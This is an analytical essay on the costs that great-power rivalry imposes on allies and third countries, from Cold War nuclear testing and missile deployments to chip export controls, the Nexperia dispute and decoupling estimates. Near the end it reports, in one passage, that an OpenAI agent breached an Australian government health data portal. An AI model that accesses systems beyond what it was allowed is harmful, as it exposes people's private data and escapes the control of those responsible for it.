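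Only some of these costs come from signalling. A government that blocks a chip sale to slow its rival would succeed just as well if nobody found out, but one that stations missiles abroad to show commitment needs both the rival and the ally to notice. Costs that would remain if nobody were watching come from ordinary rivalry over trade or military power.

### An ally's two fears

Glenn Snyder gave the standard account of an ally's position in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). An ally fears abandonment, in which its protector fails to help it when it is attacked, and entrapment, in which its protector drags it into a war over interests it does not share. Easing one fear tends to worsen the other, because an ally that firmly backs its protector is less likely to lose its support but more likely to end up in its wars.

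This dilemma interacts with the security dilemma between the rivals. If the protector takes a hard line against its rival, it reassures allies that fear abandonment but alarms those that fear entrapment. Conciliating the rival has the opposite effects. Snyder's example is the period from 1904 to 1914, which ended with Germany backing Austria-Hungary partly because it feared losing its only dependable ally.

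In an invented example, a government puts its loss at 100 if its protector abandons it in an attack, and at 60 if its protector drags it into a war. It sees a 10 per cent chance of abandonment and a 5 per cent chance of entrapment, so its expected loss is 13. If hosting its protector's missiles would cut the chance of abandonment to 4 per cent and raise the chance of entrapment to 12 per cent, its expected loss would fall to 11.2 and it should accept them. If the chance of entrapment would instead rise to 16 per cent, its expected loss would be 13.6 and it should refuse. Two parties in the same parliament could easily disagree over whether that chance is 12 or 16 per cent.

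Protection can also fail. Paul Huth studied 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defend an ally, and in 41 per cent the adversary escalated anyway (cited in Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, 2026).

### Nuclear tests on other peoples' land

Some of the people harmed most by the nuclear race had no government that could refuse nuclear tests. The United States took the Marshall Islands from Japan in 1944 and administered them from 1947 as a United Nations trust territory. Between 1946 and 1958 it carried out 67 nuclear tests there, with a total yield of about 108 megatons, roughly 7,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

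The US Navy moved 167 people off Bikini Atoll before the first nuclear tests there. On 1 March 1954 the Castle Bravo test yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had expected. Fallout reached the atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, and the Americans took two to three days to evacuate the residents. The people of Rongelap returned in 1957 but left again in 1985 because they feared contamination. Under a settlement that took effect in 1986, the United States provided a $150 million fund. A tribunal set up under the settlement later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which remains unpaid.

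The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, between 1949 and 1989, and 116 of them were above ground. Kazakh authorities estimate that the tests exposed about 1.5 million people to radiation. In 1989, after gas escaped from an underground test, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov started a protest movement that forced the military to cancel most of that year's remaining tests. Kazakhstan's leader closed the site in August 1991, a few months before independence.

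The first Bikini tests were partly a display, since the United States invited more than a hundred reporters, as well as foreign observers that included Soviet ones. The Soviet Union kept its first test secret, and the world learned of it from President Truman. Both governments tested mainly to find out whether their designs worked, so most of the harm from testing would have occurred even without an audience. That harm came from the race to build the weapons, and it fell on places that were far from each capital and politically weak.

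### Missiles in Western Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 km. It could destroy any city in Western Europe but could not reach most of the United States. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, warned in a London speech in October 1977 that such imbalances endangered Europe. He feared abandonment, because an American president might not risk New York to save Hamburg.

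In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. West Germany was to receive all 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, and the 464 cruise missiles were to be divided among West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. American submarines could already have hit many of the same targets. NATO wanted missiles on land largely because they would be visible and because a Soviet invasion would run into them, which would make it harder for Washington to stay out of a war.

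Much of the burden of this signal fell on the host countries, whose bases became targets. Millions of Western Europeans protested against the missiles. In October 1983 organisers counted 550,000 people at a march in The Hague, in a country of about 14 million. Schmidt's own Social Democrats, by then in opposition, turned against the plan he had helped to start. The West German parliament approved it on 22 November by 286 votes to 226. The first missiles arrived the next day, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks in Geneva.

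The Soviet Union then moved more missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia, so its allies became hosts as well. The Dutch government put off its decision until November 1985, when it agreed to take 48 cruise missiles, which never arrived. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and by 1991 they had scrapped 846 American and 1,846 Soviet ones.

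Supporters of the deployment took the treaty as proof that it had worked, since the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. They have a point, because NATO had no comparable missiles to trade before the deployment. But Moscow had rejected the same exchange in 1981, and it accepted only after Gorbachev had come to power with other reasons to cut military spending. The treaty also revived the fear of abandonment among some Western European leaders, who worried that the United States was withdrawing the weapons that tied it to their defence. Many West Germans noticed that the remaining short-range weapons, if used, would explode mostly in Germany. Fuhrmann and Sechser found that stationed weapons added no measurable protection to an alliance, which is a further reason to doubt that the signal was worth the burden on the host countries.

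### The price of joining American chip controls

American chip controls would work poorly if Chinese factories could buy the same chipmaking machines elsewhere, so Washington has pressed its allies to join. The ally with the most at stake is the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked the first sale of an EUV machine to China.

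Chinese chipmakers turned to ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that they bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips now depend on them. In 2023, the Netherlands restricted some of these machines and Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026 by members of both American parties, would give allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions. After that, Washington could apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill would also end the servicing of more than 300 ASML machines already in China. ASML's finance chief says a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026).

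The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill. The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* quotes him as saying his country wants to protect sensitive technology, but voluntarily and without "coercion across borders". In late November, while Congress considered adding the bill to its annual defence legislation, he told the Dutch parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do." Bakolia (2026), in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*, reports that the Dutch foreign minister had just been in Beijing, where the two governments agreed to keep talking about export restrictions.

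So far the AI boom has hidden much of the cost. China provided 33 per cent of ASML's revenue of €32.7 billion in 2025, or nearly €11 billion. For 2026, the company expects China to provide about 20 per cent of revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion, or about €9 billion. Its sales in China would fall by almost €2 billion while its total sales rose by about €12 billion. Some of the fall is probably due to earlier stockpiling by Chinese customers rather than new restrictions.

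Sales in China by Japan's five largest makers of chip equipment fell by at least 10 per cent to 1.47 trillion yen ($9.2 billion) in the year to March 2026, the first fall on record, according to Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’*. The newspaper's Chinese experts blame Japan's own restrictions, but the *Nikkei Asia* analysis on which it relies attributes the fall to Beijing's support for Chinese suppliers. Both may be right, because the restrictions gave Chinese factories another reason to buy at home. Even so, Tokyo Electron, the largest of the five, expects its operating profit to grow by nearly 90 per cent (Chiang 2026, *TEL sees 90% profit surge as AI chip demand stays strong*).

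Allied governments also complain that the burden is uneven. The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned about $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, roughly a third of their sales. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* reports that much of this equipment now comes from the American firms' plants in Singapore and Malaysia, while direct shipments from the United States fell by 34 per cent to about $2 billion. China's imports of chipmaking equipment from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. The rivalry has therefore brought factories to Singapore and Malaysia but taken Chinese customers from Dutch and Japanese firms.

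None of these losses comes from signalling, and a purely commercial rivalry pursued by the same means would cause the same losses. But the Netherlands and Japan both rely on American protection, which may help explain why they went along. In that case, accepting part of the losses was a way to signal loyalty to the United States.

### Ranking the world in three tiers

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted every country into tiers by how freely it could buy advanced American AI chips. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could buy almost none.

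Well over a hundred countries fell into the middle tier. Each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 leading chips over three years, with more available to approved companies and to governments that signed security agreements. The largest American cloud companies could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one of these countries. The tier included Israel, Switzerland, India, Singapore and Poland, a NATO member that borders Ukraine. Poland objected publicly, and so did the European Commission, because the rule divided the EU's single market.

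The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and said that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. The rule was mainly meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries, which does not require sending a signal to anyone. But a public ranking also shows each government how far Washington trusts it, and an ally that already fears abandonment will notice its place. Poland was harmed in this way even though the rule never took effect.

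That week Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). American and Emirati companies announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new Saudi state company. That November, Washington approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced chips each to Humain and the Emirati company G42. G42 had already made a concession by removing Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

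The Gulf states could bargain because they had money and energy and because Washington feared that they would otherwise buy from China. Malaysia had less room to bargain. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. In July the government began requiring permits for re-exporting American AI chips. A White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot of remotely using Nvidia chips in Thailand after it released a model that nearly matched American ones, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). China's government rejected the accusation. Such countries may now lose their Chinese customers because of the American rule of November 2026 on data centres abroad.

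### Caught in the exchange: Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use by the thousand. It has no part in the competition for advanced AI, but the United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024, and the half-ownership rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to Nexperia. Dutch court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption.

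The Dutch government took control of Nexperia at the end of September, citing national security, and denied acting under American pressure. A court suspended the chief executive. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips, and Honda halted some production. Beijing lifted the ban after Trump and Xi met that October, and the Dutch gave up control in November, calling this a "show of goodwill", according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

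Nexperia remains split. In August 2026 a Chinese court froze its shares in its Chinese subsidiaries, worth about $318 million, for three years. Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, in damages (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*, 2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others, accusing them of building a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). In November an Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the order has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

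A company subject to American and Chinese rules may be unable to obey both. In 2026 China adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign firms that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If the MATCH Act passes, ASML could break American rules by repairing a machine in Shanghai and Chinese rules by refusing.

China's export block was partly a signal of its control over a supply chain, since it showed the Dutch government how quickly European car factories would stop. The signal did not depend on a lead in technology or the prestige of being first.

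### What a technological split would cost

In *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021) at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated the damage if trade in high technology between blocs nearly stopped. They combined three effects: countries lose export markets and pay more for imports, labour and capital move to industries where they are less productive, and ideas spread more slowly across borders. They estimated that research abroad had added 0.4 to 0.5 per cent a year to labour productivity in the leading countries between 2000 and 2013.

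They then varied what other countries could do. In one version, countries other than China and the United States trade freely with both. In another, each joins the bloc of whichever of the two it trades with more and stops exchanging high-technology goods with the other. The table gives the long-run percentage change in output, counting only the effect of resources shifting between industries.

| Economy | Free to trade with both | Must join one bloc |
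|---|---|---|
| China | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| United States | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Germany | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| South Korea | 0.1 | −2.0 |
| Malaysia | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| Japan | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Mexico | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Most third countries roughly break even or gain a little if they can deal with both sides. If they have to choose one, Germany, South Korea and Malaysia lose a larger share of their output than either rival. Mexico gains because it trades mostly with the United States and would face less competition there. With all three effects included, the losses reach about 5 per cent of output for many economies.

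These estimates describe an extreme case. The IMF team counted cars and machinery as high technology along with electronics, so the model covers far more than AI. The team sorted countries into blocs by trade alone, which puts Japan in a Chinese bloc although it hosts American troops. The model leaves out foreign investment and government attempts to replace lost technology. It also treats barriers alike, whatever their motive, so it would predict the same losses from any trade rivalry severe enough to split the market.

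Other estimates vary with how severe a split they assume. A 2023 IMF staff note, reported by Daily Sabah, put the cost of fragmentation at 0.2 to 7 per cent of world output, and at 8 to 12 per cent for some countries if technology also split. *The Price of De-Risking* (Cerdeiro, Kamali and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effect of China and the rich countries returning to their trade links of 2000. World output would fall by 4.5 per cent in the long run if they moved production home, and by up to 1.8 per cent if they moved it to friendly countries.

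The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) puts the damage already done at $213 billion to $307 billion a year. According to NERA, an economic consultancy, the estimate includes tariffs and lower productivity from investment restrictions and exclusion from payment systems. Existing policies cost Western countries more than unaligned ones. Under further escalation, unaligned countries would lose more, with a hit to growth of 10.7 per cent outside the main blocs, against 6.4 per cent worldwide.

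Evidence from actual trade up to 2023 is more encouraging. Bonadio, Huo and colleagues used trade between 187 countries to infer how trade costs had changed since 2015. About a quarter of countries had moved closer to the United States, another quarter to China, and half to neither. Because trade became cheaper within each group as it became more expensive between them, the median country's real income rose by about 0.6 per cent, and that of unaligned countries by about 0.8 per cent. The data end before the tariffs and rare earth controls of 2025 and cover all goods, so they cannot show what a split in AI would do.

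The two sets of results agree on one point, that third countries do fairly well while they can trade with both sides. *AI in a Fragmenting World* (Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that countries that keep links with several technology powers could end up better off than if no split had occurred, provided they prepare well. The Gulf states are trying to do this. Saudi Arabia's trade has moved towards China, by Bonadio and colleagues' measure, while its AI chips come from the United States.

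Poorer and less prepared countries have fewer such options. In the model from *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026), economies that lag in AI always lose more than advanced ones, and the poorest households lose 40 to 80 per cent more than the richest tenth. Each further step towards separation also costs more than the last. But the size of the losses depends heavily on how easily AI replaces workers, which nobody yet knows.

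### Wars as testing grounds, and accidents

Economic models leave out the people who live where the rivals' weapons are used. Kempkey and colleagues study conflicts other than wars between great powers, and consider Ukraine the clearest laboratory for military AI. Russia's Lancet drones carry Nvidia processors that help them recognise targets. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Both armies have cut development times from years to months.

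The weapons then spread. Russia has used Iranian Shahed drones in Ukraine, and lessons from the war have improved systems that Iran later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Kempkey and colleagues think it close to certain that small wars speed up the development and spread of such weapons. They are much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely, partly because cheap drones in Ukraine seem to favour the defender.

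A weapon that has worked in battle is more convincing than one shown at a parade, so the great powers have a reason to want their equipment used in other people's wars. Nobody has shown that the United States or China prolonged a war for this purpose. Ukraine serves as a testing ground, but it wants the technology because it needs it to survive, and it gains protection as well as bearing the damage.

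Fear can drive local rivals to arm against each other, as it can great powers. China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, India tested one in 1974, and Pakistan followed in 1998, after further Indian tests. Kempkey and colleagues see a new danger in India and Pakistan now having opposing great-power patrons. The arrangement is less new than they suggest, because in the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, the Soviet Union backed India while the United States and China leaned towards Pakistan. Here the patrons are the ones at risk of entrapment, since a local war could draw them in. In the South China Sea, likewise, a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships could bring the American defence treaty with the Philippines into play. None of the dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts led to a direct war between the superpowers, but Kempkey and colleagues doubt that leaders will have as much time to calm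 a crisis when AI speeds up the fighting.

AI has already caused harm in an allied country without a war. In 2026, Australia said that a government health data portal had been breached by an agent from OpenAI, a company based in the United States, which protects Australia. No government was sending a signal, and an agent built for a purely commercial market could have done the same. Competition between states adds to the danger only if it makes companies or their regulators less careful.

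Racing states may take risks that harm allies and third countries because they do not bear all the losses themselves. Suppose that cutting safety tests is worth 10 to a racing state and adds a 15 per cent chance of an accident that would cause a loss of 40 to that state and 60 to other countries. The state's own expected loss is 6, so it cuts the tests, although the total expected loss is 15. The models of risky races by Emery-Xu and Stafford and their colleagues include only the two competitors, so they leave out the harm to other countries.

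Third countries also have little say over the remedy. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 connects the United States and China, and nothing in the two governments' statements obliges either of them to warn Australia.
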